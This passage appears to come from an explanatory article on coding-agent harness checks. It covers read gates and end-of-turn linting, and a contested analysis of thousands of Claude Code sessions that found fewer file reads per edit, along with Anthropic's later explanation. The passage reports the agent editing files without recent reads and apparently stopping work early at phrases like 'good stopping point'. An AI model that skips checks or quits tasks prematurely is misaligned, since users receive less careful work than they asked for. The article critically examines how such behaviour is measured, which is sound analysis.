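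Checking files at the end of the turn is more practical than blocking every shell command that writes to a file, which would also stop package installs and code generators. The harness can use Git to list the files that are new or have changed since the last commit, then run the linter on all of them, however the agent changed them. This would find `enumediscount_rate` but not the shipping error. It also comes too late to establish whether the agent had read each file before changing it.

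### Fewer reads in a product with a read gate

Data from one group of Claude Code users appear to show a read gate failing on a large scale. In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at AMD, complained on GitHub that Claude Code could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* linked the GitHub account to her. Fortune (2026) reported the complaint as part of a wider backlash, with some users saying they had cancelled their subscriptions.

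The complaint drew on an analysis of 6,852 sessions with 234,760 tool calls. Ben Vanik, who works with Laurenzo, posted the text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). These are its figures on reading, with the total number of edits worked out from the other two numbers:

| Period in 2026 | Reads per edit | Edits without a recent read | Total edits |
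|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 72 (6.2%) | about 1,160 |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 3,476 (24.2%) | about 14,360 |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 5,028 (33.7%) | about 14,920 |

By March, a third of the edits were to files the model had not read recently. Yet Li found that the code of version 2.1.88, which predates the 10 April release, prevented Claude Code from editing a file it hadn't read.

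The two findings are compatible, because the analysis and the gate count different things. The analysis counts an edit if the model had not read the file "in its recent tool history", and neither that passage nor the description of the method defines "recent". The gate accepts a read from any point in the session. Several kinds of edit could therefore appear in the table without any failure of the gate:

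- The agent read the file, worked elsewhere for a long time, and then came back to edit it.
- The agent created the file itself, or edited it several times after a single read.
- The agent received the text in another way that the harness accepts but the analysis doesn't count, such as a shell command.
- The agent tried to edit an unread file and the gate refused. A log of tool calls includes refused calls unless someone filters them out.

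The last possibility would mean that some of the 5,028 edits never took effect.

The fall in reads per edit is also consistent with a working read gate. An agent that reads a file once and then edits it five times makes 0.2 reads per edit, and none of its edits is blind. Reads beyond the first usually go to other files, such as callers and tests. The gate doesn't require these, so an agent can stop reading them without triggering a refusal. If the figures reflect a real change in behaviour, agents are doing less of the reading that helps them understand a file's surroundings.

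The analysis describes one such error, in which the model inserted new declarations between a function and the comment that documents it. The code still compiles, but the comment now appears to describe something else. The analysis claims that this never happened in the first period because the model always read the file first. That claim contradicts its count of 72 edits without a recent read.

Such a slip is easier to understand because Claude wrote the analysis, as benvanik says at the top of the text. vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6. The analysis also reports that a hook written to catch phrases such as "good stopping point" fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, and TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* repeats this contrast. That figure needs similar caution,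 because the users added each phrase after an incident and the hook may not have existed early enough to catch anything sooner.

The comparison over time also has a weak starting point, because the first period contains only about 1,160 edits, a thirteenth as many as the last. The work also changed. In February the team ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a compiler project, and in March it ran five to ten or more across ten projects. Writing new code takes fewer reads per edit than changing old code, so a different mix of tasks could explain some of the fall.

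#### Anthropic's explanation

The analysis blamed a reduction in the model's reasoning, partly because reasoning text had disappeared from the session logs. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that Anthropic had only hidden this text. The model analysing the logs might have classified hidden reasoning as missing. The counts of reads and edits don't depend on the reasoning text, so this objection doesn't affect them.

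Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later confirmed that quality had suffered and gave three causes:

1. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
2. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The model went on working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
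3. On 16 April, it added an instruction to write shorter messages. In a broader set of tests, one evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

The account doesn't discuss reads per edit, and most of the fall came before any of the three changes. The ratio dropped from 21.8 in the week of 26 January to 6.3 the next week, and from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the next. It then declined more slowly, to 1.6 in the week of 30 March. The lower effort setting and the bug may have contributed to this later decline, but the instruction came after the data ended.

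An earlier change fits the mid-February drop better, though it came too late to explain the larger drop before it. Cherny wrote that on 9 February, when Claude Opus 4.6 launched, Claude Code switched to a mode in which the model determines how long it reasons. According to vibecodehq, he later acknowledged that this mode provided too little reasoning on some turns. But the new model and mode arrived together, so the weekly figures can't show which of them changed how much the agent read. They also can't show whether the team's own work had changed by then.
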